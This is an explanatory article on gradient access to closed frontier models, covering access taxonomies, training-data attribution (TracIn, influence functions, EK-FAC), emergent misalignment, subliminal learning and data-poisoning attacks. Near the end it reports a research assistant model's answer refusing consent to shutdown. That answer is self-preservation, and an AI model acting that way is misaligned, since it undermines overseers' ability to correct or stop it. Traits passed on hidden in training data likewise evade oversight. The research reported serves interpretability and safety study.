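# Gradient access to frontier AI models for outside researchers: what it makes possible and what it exposes

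## Gradients and the levels of access to a closed model

A gradient is a list of rates of change. In an AI model, it gives the rate at which the model's output or error would change with a small change to each number inside the model or each part of its input. Developers compute gradients all the time because training requires them. Researchers also use gradients to estimate which training examples contributed to a behaviour, find the parts of a model that produce an output, and search for inputs that make a model misbehave.

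Computing a gradient requires the model's internal numbers, which the companies behind most frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) keep private. These companies provide answers through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), a service that other programs can query. Models offered this way are called closed models, while open-weight models are those whose internal numbers anyone can download. A third party, meaning a researcher, evaluator or auditor who does not work for the developer, can therefore compute gradients on an open-weight model but almost never on a closed one.

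### How training uses a gradient

A language model is a large formula. It takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a raw score called a logit for every token that might come next. A standard conversion turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The adjustable numbers in the formula are called parameters, or weights. The model computes the logits through many layers of arithmetic, whose intermediate values are called activations. The activations change with the input text, even though the parameters stay fixed after training.

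Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the model is on an example. The usual loss for language models is cross-entropy. *Tinker Documentation*, Thinking Machines' manual for a commercial training service, defines it as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct tokens. The loss on a token is about 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred, and zero if it gave a probability of one.

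The parameter gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Suppose one parameter's entry is 2. Raising that parameter by 0.001 would raise the loss by about 0.002, so the training program lowers it instead. Gradient descent makes such a correction to every parameter at once:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step. The program then takes another batch of examples and repeats the process, usually with refinements that smooth the steps.

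Backpropagation computes the whole gradient from one pass forward through the model and one pass back. It uses the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies the two rates of change when one quantity affects another through a middle step. In principle a developer could instead change one parameter at a time and rerun the model, but a model with a trillion parameters would need a trillion reruns for each gradient.

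A model with two parameters is enough to show it. The input x is 2. The first layer multiplies it by w₁ = 3, which gives an activation h of 6, and the second layer multiplies that by w₂ = 0.5, which gives an output of 3. The correct answer is 5, and the loss here is the squared error, (3 − 5)² = 4. Backpropagation starts at the loss and works towards the input:

- The loss changes with the output at a rate of 2 × (3 − 5) = −4.
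- The output is w₂ × h, so the loss changes with w₂ at −4 × 6 = −24, and with h at −4 × 0.5 = −2.
- The activation h is w₁ × x, so the loss changes with w₁ at −2 × 2 = −4, and with x at −2 × 3 = −6.

The parameter gradient is the pair −4 and −24. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step moves w₁ to 3.04 and w₂ to 0.74. The output rises to about 4.5 and the loss falls from 4 to about 0.25.

### Gradients for parameters, inputs and activations

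The backward pass also gave rates of −6 for the input and −2 for the activation. These rates describe how sensitive this one result is to each, not how to correct the model, so they are useful for a different kind of research.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort attribution methods by what they attribute a model's output to. Some attribute it to parts of the input, and these use the input gradient. The classic example is the saliency map, which marks the pixels to which an image classifier's answer is most sensitive. Others attribute the output to components inside the model, such as single neurons, and the gradient-based versions of these use gradients with respect to activations. Methods that trace a behaviour back to training data need the parameter gradient at least twice, once for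 the training example and once for the output under study. Input gradients are harder to apply to text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Researchers instead take the gradient with respect to the embedding, the list of numbers into which the model converts each token.

The two kinds of gradient also reveal different information. In the small model above, the entry for w₁ came from multiplying by the input x, so a parameter gradient contains information about the example used to compute it. This matters when that example is somebody's private data. The entry for x came from multiplying by the weights, so an input gradient contains information about the model, which its developer may regard as a trade secret.

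Parameter gradients are also much larger than input gradients. A parameter gradient has one number per parameter, so for a hypothetical model of one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, the gradient for one example fills two terabytes. A thousand examples would fill two petabytes, so anyone comparing gradients across a training set has to compress them or discard them along the way. The input gradient for a prompt of a thousand tokens, with ten thousand numbers in each embedding, fills about 20 megabytes, a hundred-thousandth the size of one example's parameter gradient.

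### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies the long-used software-testing terms black, grey and white box to AI. With black-box access, a user can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as output token probabilities or certain activations. White-box access is full access, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to material that is not part of the model, such as documentation and training data.

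Every version of this scheme classes gradients as white-box access, but the versions differ on other kinds of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes logits and ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box, and fine-tuning with a user-designed loss as white-box. Casper and colleagues treat all fine-tuning as beyond grey-box. A reader told that an evaluator had "grey-box access" therefore still has to ask what the evaluator could do.

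The scheme in Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) is more useful for that, because it classifies access by what a researcher can do with the model rather than as black-, grey- or white-box. It lists nineteen forms of access in five categories. Bucknall and Trager also checked which of these OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered through their APIs in August 2023.

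| Category | Forms of access | On offer in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Basic sampling; logits and probabilities; choice of sampling algorithm | All three forms, though only OpenAI showed probabilities, for up to five tokens |
| Fine-tuning | On supplied examples; with a custom loss; with reinforcement learning | Supplied examples only, from OpenAI, on base GPT-3 models |
| Inspecting | Parameters; activations and attention; gradients (item C.3); embeddings and values passed between layers; custom computations on any of these | None |
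| Modifying | Parameters; activations and attention; embeddings and values passed between layers; custom changes to any of these | None |
| Background information | Training data; snapshots from during training; families of related models; facts about architecture and training | Model families, from OpenAI and Anthropic |

Item C.3 is the ability to see the gradient of a loss with respect to the model's weights, as computed by backpropagation, without applying the resulting update. Taken literally, that covers only the parameter gradient. But two of the three works that Bucknall and Trager cite as examples of its use, Olah and colleagues' *Feature Visualization* and Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, rely on gradients with respect to inputs and activations, so a service that provided only what C.3 describes would support neither. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should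 be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, call such taxonomies provisional, and C.3 is one item that needs to be split.

### Who studied which models before 2023

Bucknall and Trager gathered 66 papers in April 2023 to find out what kinds of access safety researchers had used. They began with work published since 2020 by five organisations (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture), filtered it for relevance, and added papers that cited it. They then recorded whether the researchers had reached the models from inside the organisation that built them, through an API, through a public release, or through some mixture of these.

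| Researchers | Internal access | API | Openly released model | Mixture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 37 |
| Universities | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Joint teams | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 32 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 66 |

The research topic mattered as much as the employer. None of the 19 papers on alignment (making models behave as people intend) or the 25 on interpretability (explaining how models work inside) relied on an API alone. Five of the 15 papers that evaluated models' capabilities or safety did. Most evaluation at the time consisted of asking models questions and scoring the answers, which requires only an API.

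The sample started from companies' publications and so favors them, which makes the 32 papers with internal access weak evidence of the field's true proportions. This bias does not as easily explain the contrast between company and university researchers. A count of published papers also leaves out projects that nobody could start. To study those, Bucknall and Trager used interviews with 12 researchers, eight of them with academic affiliations. Seven, all academics, described access as a major factor in which projects they took on. One recalled entire projects that a university lab had passed over because it lacked access.

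Interviewees mentioned gradients less than one might expect. One said that interpretability techniques work on activations by default. Another, who studied how models store memories in their parameters, said that testing this meant passing a gradient through a layer, and that letting an outside scientist do so would expose the weights. A third never needed to read the weights and only wanted to run an optimisation algorithm on chosen parts of the model. A service could run it on request, but would still reveal details of the architecture, such as the number of layers.

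Bucknall and Trager listed gradients as essential for some research on robustness, meaning how well models hold up under attack or in unfamiliar conditions, but they based that judgement on seven papers. They left all inspection of internals out of the research API they recommended because they considered the internals sensitive and the methods for using them immature. All of this describes the field in early 2023.

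### Using gradients without holding the weights

For years, outsiders have been able to use gradients to change closed models through fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, and the developer's servers compute the gradients, apply them and discard them. The customer can then query the changed model, but never receives the gradients and may not know which parameters they altered. One of the interviewees suspected that OpenAI's service trained only a small part of the model, but had no way to check. OpenAI is now closing that service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

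Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines, gives users a lot of control over training without showing them a gradient. The user supplies the data and, if needed, a loss function. One command has the server compute and accumulate gradients, and a second applies them. The documented outputs are the loss and the log-probabilities of the tokens. The gradients are also smaller than a full parameter gradient because Tinker uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A. If W is 10,000 by 10,000, it holds 100 million numbers, while B and A together hold 640,000 at the default rank of 32. Only B and A are trained. Since the underlying models are open-weight, a user who wants the full gradient can download the model and compute it elsewhere.

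That route is open to anyone who has the weights, the code to run them and enough hardware. They can compute every gradient described above by backpropagation, for any input and any loss. But some gradient research needs more than the weights. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that questions about the effect of training data often require the data itself and checkpoints saved during training, and that many open-weight releases include neither.

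A user who has gradients can't always recover the weights. In the two-parameter model, a user who sees the input gradient of −6 and knows the output and the correct answer can work out that w₁ × w₂ = 1.5. But weights of 3 and 0.5 fit that, and so do 1 and 1.5, so the user can't tell which weights the model has. If the same user could also see the parameter gradient, its entries of −4 and −24 would determine both weights. Recovering weights is much harder in real networks, but the same principle applies, and how much a service reveals depends on which gradients it returns, how many, and in how much detail.

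Much of the policy debate concerns this difference between using a model's internals and possessing them. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" access for an arrangement in which users can run any process on the system, including gradient-based attacks, but cannot copy its parameters. This is a demanding case of structured access, a term that Bucknall and Trager take from Toby Shevlane, who uses it to mean "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The controls must prevent harmful use and stop users from escaping them by modifying or reproducing the system. The second requirement is the difficult one to meet when users have access to gradients. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), resource limits aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

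## What a gradient shows about a training update

Each time a model's parameters are updated on a training example, its answers to unrelated questions also change, because all of its answers depend on the same parameters. A researcher with access to gradients can estimate these side effects before anyone makes the update.

### The dot-product rule

Call the text whose loss the researcher cares about the query. It might be a correct answer, or a harmful one that the researcher wants to explain. If every parameter moves a little, the query's loss changes by roughly the sum of each movement times the matching entry in the query's parameter gradient. A gradient-descent step on a training example moves each parameter by −η times its entry in the training example's gradient, where η (eta) is the learning rate. Putting the two together gives:

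change in query loss ≈ −η × (query gradient · training gradient)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. In a model with two parameters, the query's gradient might be (1, 3) and η might be 0.01.

- Example A has the gradient (2, −1). The dot product is 1 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = −1, so a step on A raises the query's loss by about 0.01.
- Example B has the gradient (3, 1). The dot product is 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 6, so a step on B lowers the query's loss by about 0.06.

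If the query is a harmful answer, training on B therefore makes that answer more likely. Neither example has to be worded like the query, because the result depends only on whether the example's gradient points in a similar direction to the query's.

### Adding up a whole training run

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) turned this rule into an attribution method called TracIn. The paper defines a training example's ideal influence on a query as the total drop in the query's loss over all the steps that used that example. If each step uses one example, the influences of all the examples add up exactly to the drop in the query's loss over the whole run. TracIn replaces each exact drop with the dot-product estimate. When a step uses a batch of b examples, each example gets 1/b of its own dot product, since the batch's gradient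 is the average of theirs.

Doing this at every step would mean replaying the whole run. The practical version uses checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that developers save at intervals during training:

influence ≈ sum over checkpoints of η × (query gradient · training gradient)

Both gradients are computed at the checkpoint's parameters, and η is the learning rate for that stretch of training. If the gradients in the example above stayed the same at three checkpoints, B would score 0.18 and A would score −0.03.

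The method therefore requires checkpoints, learning rates and the training data as well as gradients. A model's final weights supply only one term of the sum. Garima and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did, because gradients shrink once the loss has levelled off. The learning rates may be the easiest item to do without, since weighting all checkpoints equally gave similar results in one of their image-classification tests. The formula can also estimate what effect a text would have had if it had been in the training data. A third party with gradients and checkpoints but no training data could test its own texts this way, but couldn't find out which of the developer's texts had mattered.

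The approximation can be very good for single steps. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the estimated and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978. Garima and colleagues also trained an image classifier after giving 10% of its training images a wrong label, then ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, while two other methods found fewer than half. This is good evidence that TracIn can find odd examples, but weaker evidence that it can explain a particular output, which requires comparing different texts.

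### What the rule leaves out

Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, and rarely with plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square. It divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square, so parameters with small gradients move about as far as parameters with large ones. On the first step, before there is any history, every parameter moves by about the learning rate η, and the sign of its gradient determines only the direction.

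Using Adam instead of plain gradient descent can change whether a training example raises or lowers the query's loss. A third example, C, has the gradient (4, −1). Its dot product with the query gradient (1, 3) is 1, so plain gradient descent would lower the query's loss by 0.01. Adam's first step moves the two parameters by −0.01 and +0.01, which changes the query's loss by 1 × (−0.01) + 3 × 0.01, a rise of 0.02. Each example also affects later updates, because Adam's running averages retain part of its gradient.

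The obvious fix is to replace the training gradient in the dot product with the update that Adam would make. *LESS* (2024), a method for choosing fine-tuning data, does this, and its Adam version generally chose data as well as or better than its plain gradient descent version. The library *dattri-LLM* (2026) treats LESS as TracIn with rescaled gradients, compared only by direction. Without such a fix, the mismatch can be severe. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.11 between scores that assume plain gradient descent and examples' true contributions under Adam.

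Step size matters too, because a gradient is the slope at one point and predicts the change in loss less accurately for larger steps. The two-parameter model in the previous section had a loss of 4 and a gradient of (−4, −24). If it takes a step on the same example with a learning rate of 0.01, the rule predicts a drop of 0.01 × (16 + 576) = 5.92, which is more than the whole loss. The actual drop is about 3.75. With a learning rate of 0.001, the predicted drop is 0.592 and the actual drop is 0.571.

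Fine-tuning steps on real language models are often small enough for the rule to work. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) finds that the rule tracks the actual change in a target logit well for small and moderate steps but fails for very large ones. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, used first-order estimates to predict how fine-tuning would change the margin by which a model favours a fact it knows. In models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.974 to 0.998. But the same approach failed to predict which facts a model would forget. In the smallest model, forgetting required parameter changes far beyond the range in which Su and Zhang had checked their estimates.

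The order of the examples also makes a difference, since a step on A changes the parameters and therefore changes B's gradient before B's turn comes. For two steps of plain gradient descent, the gap between the parameters after A-then-B and after B-then-A is approximately:

η² × (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Here g_A and g_B are the two gradients, and the matrices H_A and H_B give how each gradient entry changes with each parameter. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, measured this gap for pairs of tasks in nine language models of 82 million to 7 billion parameters. Typical single updates remained predictable up to the largest step size tested. But in more than a third of the combinations of model and task pair, order began to matter within that range, at step sizes that varied about a thousandfold. The formula matched the measured gap almost exactly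 when both came from the same batches of data. It did not predict the effects on new data, so researchers can't yet use it to correct an attribution score in advance.

TracIn misses part of this interaction because it credits an example only with the change at its own steps, not with how those steps affected the gradients of later examples. Its scores also don't measure what would happen if an example were removed. If a training set contains ten copies of a text, deleting one may change almost nothing because the other nine have the same effect, but TracIn would still give each copy a share of the credit.

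### How large the errors are

Deng, Hu and colleagues measured these errors by retraining in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (May 2026). They left one example out of one training step, ran the rest of the training as before, and recorded how much the final loss on a query changed. They compared these true effects with estimates from SGD-influence, a method that follows the omission's effect through every later step, correcting for curvature. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the plain training method without Adam's rescaling.

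Deng and colleagues sort the errors into three groups. Configuration errors arise when the formula doesn't match how the developer trained the model, and the main one was assuming SGD when the optimiser was AdamW. Algorithm errors come from the first-order approximation. System errors, such as rounding and small variations between runs on the same hardware, were minor. To fix the optimiser error, the researchers derived AdamW-influence, which carries the effect of the omission through AdamW's running averages as well as through the parameters. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and true effects at the highest and lowest learning rates tested, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

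| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning on instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
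| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

AdamW-influence did better in every setting, but the relative gains can be misleading. The largest, 500%, was a rise from 0.015 to 0.090 on the convolutional network, which is still close to no relationship. Once the formula used the right optimiser, most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example's use and the end of training. On the digit networks, AdamW-influence ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested when the batch was used shortly before the end of training.

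Deng and colleagues offer two remedies for the approximation error. One is a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. On the digit networks, its estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true error. The other is to look only a few steps ahead when choosing training data. In one digit network, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001. In all four settings where they compared strategies, choosing data during training with a short horizon did at least as well as scoring it over a completed run.

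These results support attribution for short fine-tuning runs. Tracing a frontier model's behaviour to an example from early in its pretraining is much harder because so many steps follow, and the largest model in the study had only about one billion parameters. Accurate attribution also requires more access than TracIn does. A third party would need AdamW's running averages, which add two numbers for every parameter, and a record of which examples went into each batch.

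### Training effects that the text does not show

The query can be any measure of behaviour that has a gradient, not just a single text. Researchers have used such queries to study emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and that this effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

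Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, applied the dot-product rule to both versions in a 14-billion-parameter model. Nadaf measured how much more likely the model was to give a set of misaligned answers than a set of aligned ones, then took the dot product of that measure's gradient with the first Adam step on each dataset. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, the insecure version pushed the model further towards the misaligned answers than the educational version did. The dot products correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the measure moved in later training.

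The score would have been a poor safety warning, though. A step on ordinary chat pointed towards the misaligned answers slightly more than a step on insecure code did. Much of the forecast reflected how easily the measure moved for some prompts under either dataset. Of the fine-tuned models' free-form answers, 1.8 to 5.2% were misaligned after training on the insecure version and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational one, the opposite of what the scores would suggest.

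In a more extreme case, called subliminal learning, the text gives no hint of the effect. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues prompted a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything that referred to owls. When they fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the numbers, the student came to prefer owls too.

Their paper includes a theorem that explains how this can happen. It covers a student that starts from the same parameters as the teacher did and takes one small gradient-descent step towards matching the teacher's outputs. Suppose the teacher's training moved its two parameters by (0.1, −0.2) from the shared starting point, and an output on some unrelated text has the gradient (1, 1). The teacher's output on that text is then 0.1 lower than the student's. To lower its output to match, the student reduces both parameters, say by 0.01 each. The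 dot product of the student's movement with the teacher's is −0.001 + 0.002 = 0.001, which is positive, so the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction.

Now suppose the output's gradient is (3, 1). The teacher's output is 0.1 higher, the student moves by (0.03, 0.01), and the dot product is again 0.001. In general it is the step size times the square of the difference in outputs, so it can't be negative. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate this for any number of outputs:

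student's first step ∝ JᵀJ × (teacher's movement)

J is the table of gradients for all the outputs the student tries to match. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that if the teacher moved by a single gradient step on some task, a student that moves in the same direction lowers its loss on that task, even though it has never seen the task. This follows from the dot-product rule.

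The proof requires the student and teacher to start from the same parameters, known as a shared initialisation. If they start from different parameters, the same output has a different gradient in each. The dot product is then no longer a square and can be negative.

Even when the student and teacher share a starting point, the dot product can be zero, because the outputs the student matches may not reflect what the teacher learned. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then trained students only on the teachers' outputs for handwritten digits. Students with a convolutional network picked up essentially none of the confusion, while those with a small, simpler network picked up about 40% of it.

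The theorem also covers only one step, and real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect lasts. Their teacher learned to classify handwritten digits with a network that also had three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The student learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it classified 55% of real digits correctly on average. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradients of the student's matching task and of digit classification. The two gradients agreed in direction on 78% of steps, but only weakly. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the agreeing part of the gradient at every step, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, no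 better than guessing, though it matched the spare outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the small overlap caused the learning, at least in a small network.

Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs in language models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that it required an optimiser like Adam. In their account, the training gradients contain a small but consistent push towards the teacher's trait, which a few parameters with very large gradients outweigh unless the optimiser rescales them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead of a low-rank adapter. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026), in which the teacher is a model with a fixed vector added to its activations, reports transfer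 with plain gradient descent and with full fine-tuning. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found transfer when they combined plain gradient descent with full fine-tuning in one small model. Plain gradient descent needed a much higher learning rate than Adam, which may explain some of the earlier failures.

Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models that did not share an initialisation. When student and teacher came from the same small Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both initialisation and the order of their pretraining data, 19% of students did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points. In a second model family, OLMo, sharing an initialisation helped no more than sharing the pretraining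 data. Shared initialisation is a condition of the theorem and often strengthens the effect, but subliminal learning can occur without it. Most of these experiments used small models and preferences for animals, so they don't show how easily a frontier model would pass on a more dangerous trait.

Some of the signal may also be detectable without gradients. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. In Pythia, students still acquired 40 to 92% of the original preference, so counting the numbers would have revealed much of the difference. In OLMo, they acquired only 5 to 36%, which suggests that most of the signal lay in how the numbers depended on the prompt and on each other.

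## How influence functions estimate which training examples shaped a behaviour

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer, and a researcher suspects that one text in the training data is responsible. The researcher could test this directly by training the model again without that text and seeing whether the answer becomes less likely. But retraining a large language model can cost millions of dollars, and the researcher would have to do it once for every suspect text. Influence functions use gradients to estimate what the retrained model would do. They also account for how removing an example would change the model's response to all the other examples, whereas the dot-product rule covers only the example's own training steps.

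### The formula

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to deep learning. The formula starts from a model trained to the lowest possible average loss. At that point the gradients of the training examples cancel out, so no small change to the parameters would lower the average loss.

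Now give one example a little extra weight, ε. Its gradient is no longer fully cancelled, so the parameters move until the pull of the other examples balances it again. How far they move depends on how quickly that pull grows, which is given by the second derivatives of the average loss. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of these second derivatives, with one entry for every pair of parameters. The new balance point satisfies:

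H × movement + ε × g_train = 0

The movement is therefore −ε × H⁻¹ × g_train, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. Taking the dot product with the query's gradient gives the effect on the query:

change in query loss ≈ −ε × (g_query · H⁻¹ g_train)

With N training examples, setting ε to 1/N adds a second copy of the example and setting it to −1/N removes the example.

In the previous section, the query had the gradient (1, 3), example A had (2, −1) and example B had (3, 1). Suppose that H is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, so the loss curves ten times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides the first entry of a gradient by 10 and leaves the second alone:

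- A becomes (0.2, −1), and its dot product with the query's gradient changes from −1 to −2.8.
- B becomes (0.3, 1), and its dot product changes from 6 to 3.3.

In a training set of 1,000 examples, a second copy of A would raise the query's loss by about 0.0028, and a second copy of B would lower it by about 0.0033. A now has almost as much influence as B. In A's original score, the first parameter's contribution of 2 offset most of the second parameter's −3. But the rest of the training set strongly constrains the first parameter, so a second copy of A would barely change it, and most of the offset disappears.

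Published influence scores don't all use the same sign convention. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) reverses the sign, so a positive score means that removing the example would make the model less confident in its answer. The rest of this section follows that convention, so B has a positive influence and A has a negative one.

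### Why H cannot be inverted for a large model

H has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it has 49 quintillion entries, which would fill about 98 exabytes at two bytes each. Direct inversion requires an amount of computation that grows with the cube of the matrix's width.

Even with unlimited computing power, inverting H would usually be impossible for a large network, because its parameters can change in many directions without affecting the training loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, so inverting H would mean dividing by zero. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point. At the point where they stop, the curvature can be negative in some directions, which would make the formula predict that the parameters move the wrong way.

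*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) makes two changes to deal with this. It replaces H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, an approximation that treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and never has negative curvature. It also adds a constant, called damping, to every curvature. The constant is a tenth of the average curvature in each layer, which would be 0.55 in the example above. The curvatures become 10.55 and 1.55, and the scores of A and B shrink to −1.7 and 2.2.

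With these changes, the formula estimates how the finished model would change if someone trained it a little more on the example while penalising changes to its parameters and its other outputs. It no longer estimates the result of retraining from scratch.

A researcher needs only the product of the inverse and the query's gradient, not the whole inverse. In the example (without damping), that product is (0.1, 3), and its dot product with each training gradient gives −2.8 and 3.3 as before. Koh and Liang approximated the product with an iterative algorithm called LiSSA, which never writes out H. Each round multiplies the current estimate by an approximation of H based on a small batch of data, which takes at least as much computation as a gradient. In the two-parameter example, the second entry takes 43 rounds to come within 1% of its correct value because the loss is much flatter along that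 parameter. Real networks often need thousands of rounds, and the algorithm has to start again for every query.

This was feasible for small models. Koh and Liang used influence functions to find mislabelled training examples and to design poisoning attacks, in which someone alters training data to cause an error of their choice. Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied the method to were image models with 300 million parameters.

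### Approximating the curvature with EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues reached 52 billion parameters with eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which other researchers had developed to speed up training. It exploits the way backpropagation computes gradients. In the two-parameter model of the first section, the gradient for w₂ was the activation entering that layer (6) multiplied by the rate at which the loss changed with the layer's output (−4). The gradient for a full weight matrix, for one token, consists of every such product of an input activation and an output rate. EK-FAC uses this in four steps:

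1. Ignore the entries of G that link different layers. This leaves a separate block for each weight matrix.
2. Split each block into two small matrices, one for the input activations and one for the output rates. This would be exact if the two varied independently. For a layer of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, the block has 10 quadrillion entries and the small matrices have 100 million each. Inverting the two small matrices is enough to invert the block. An older method, K-FAC, stops here.
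3. Find the eigenvectors of each small matrix, which are the directions that it stretches without turning. Pairing them gives 100 million directions for the layer's weights. K-FAC's independence assumption implies a curvature for each direction, and EK-FAC replaces it with the average squared gradient measured along that direction.
4. For each query, rewrite its gradient in terms of these directions, divide each entry by the measured curvature plus the damping, and convert the result back.

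To compute the gradients in steps 2 and 3, the researcher samples tokens from the model's own predictions and treats them as correct, because the average squares of these gradients match G. Collecting the statistics takes many backward passes on representative text, and the stored results for a square layer take up three times as much space as its weights. But the researcher collects them only once per model, and each query then needs only a few matrix multiplications.

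In an 810-million-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues found that the sequences ranked highest with the EK-FAC correction clearly shared words with the query, while those ranked highest by the plain dot product had no noticeable connection to it.

Computing the training gradients then took the most compute. Computing them for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining the model, and a simple implementation would repeat the work for every query. One shortcut was to score only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This takes little compute, but it misses texts that share the query's theme but not its wording.

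The better solution was to compute each training gradient once and compare it with many queries before discarding it. This requires holding hundreds of query gradients in memory. To make them fit, Grosse and colleagues compressed each layer's part of a query gradient into the product of two thin matrices of rank 32, much as LoRA represents weight updates, and found that this caused negligible error.

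### What 52 billion parameters revealed

Grosse and colleagues studied four Anthropic research models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most experiments they scored at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens each. Many of the queries were an AI assistant's answers.

In one query, the assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. Its outputs alone can't show whether such a reply comes from copying a text, imitating a kind of character or something more like planning. For the smallest model, the influential sequences included a passage about Anglican bishops in colonial America, which shared little with the query beyond words such as "existing". For the largest model, the most influential sequence came from a science-fiction story in which a computer named Hal is lonely and pleads with the crew to stay.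 Another influential sequence described a man close to death in a desert.

Other examples also suggest that larger models learn more from what a text is about and less from its exact words. For an arithmetic problem about a girl selling clips, one of the most influential training sequences for the smallest model came from a lawsuit over the clips on a lift, while the most influential for the largest model was a worked trigonometry problem. In the smallest model, English texts that influenced an English query had almost no influence on its Korean and Turkish translations, but that influence grew with model size.

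Few individual texts had much influence. Across the eight queries whose scores Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, no sequence scored above 1 and few scored above 0.1. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the sequence in the training data would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. The answers seem to have drawn on many texts, which is evidence against simple copying. For role-play, including the shutdown answer, the influential texts mostly showed or described similar behaviour, which Grosse and colleagues took as a sign of imitation rather than sophisticated planning.

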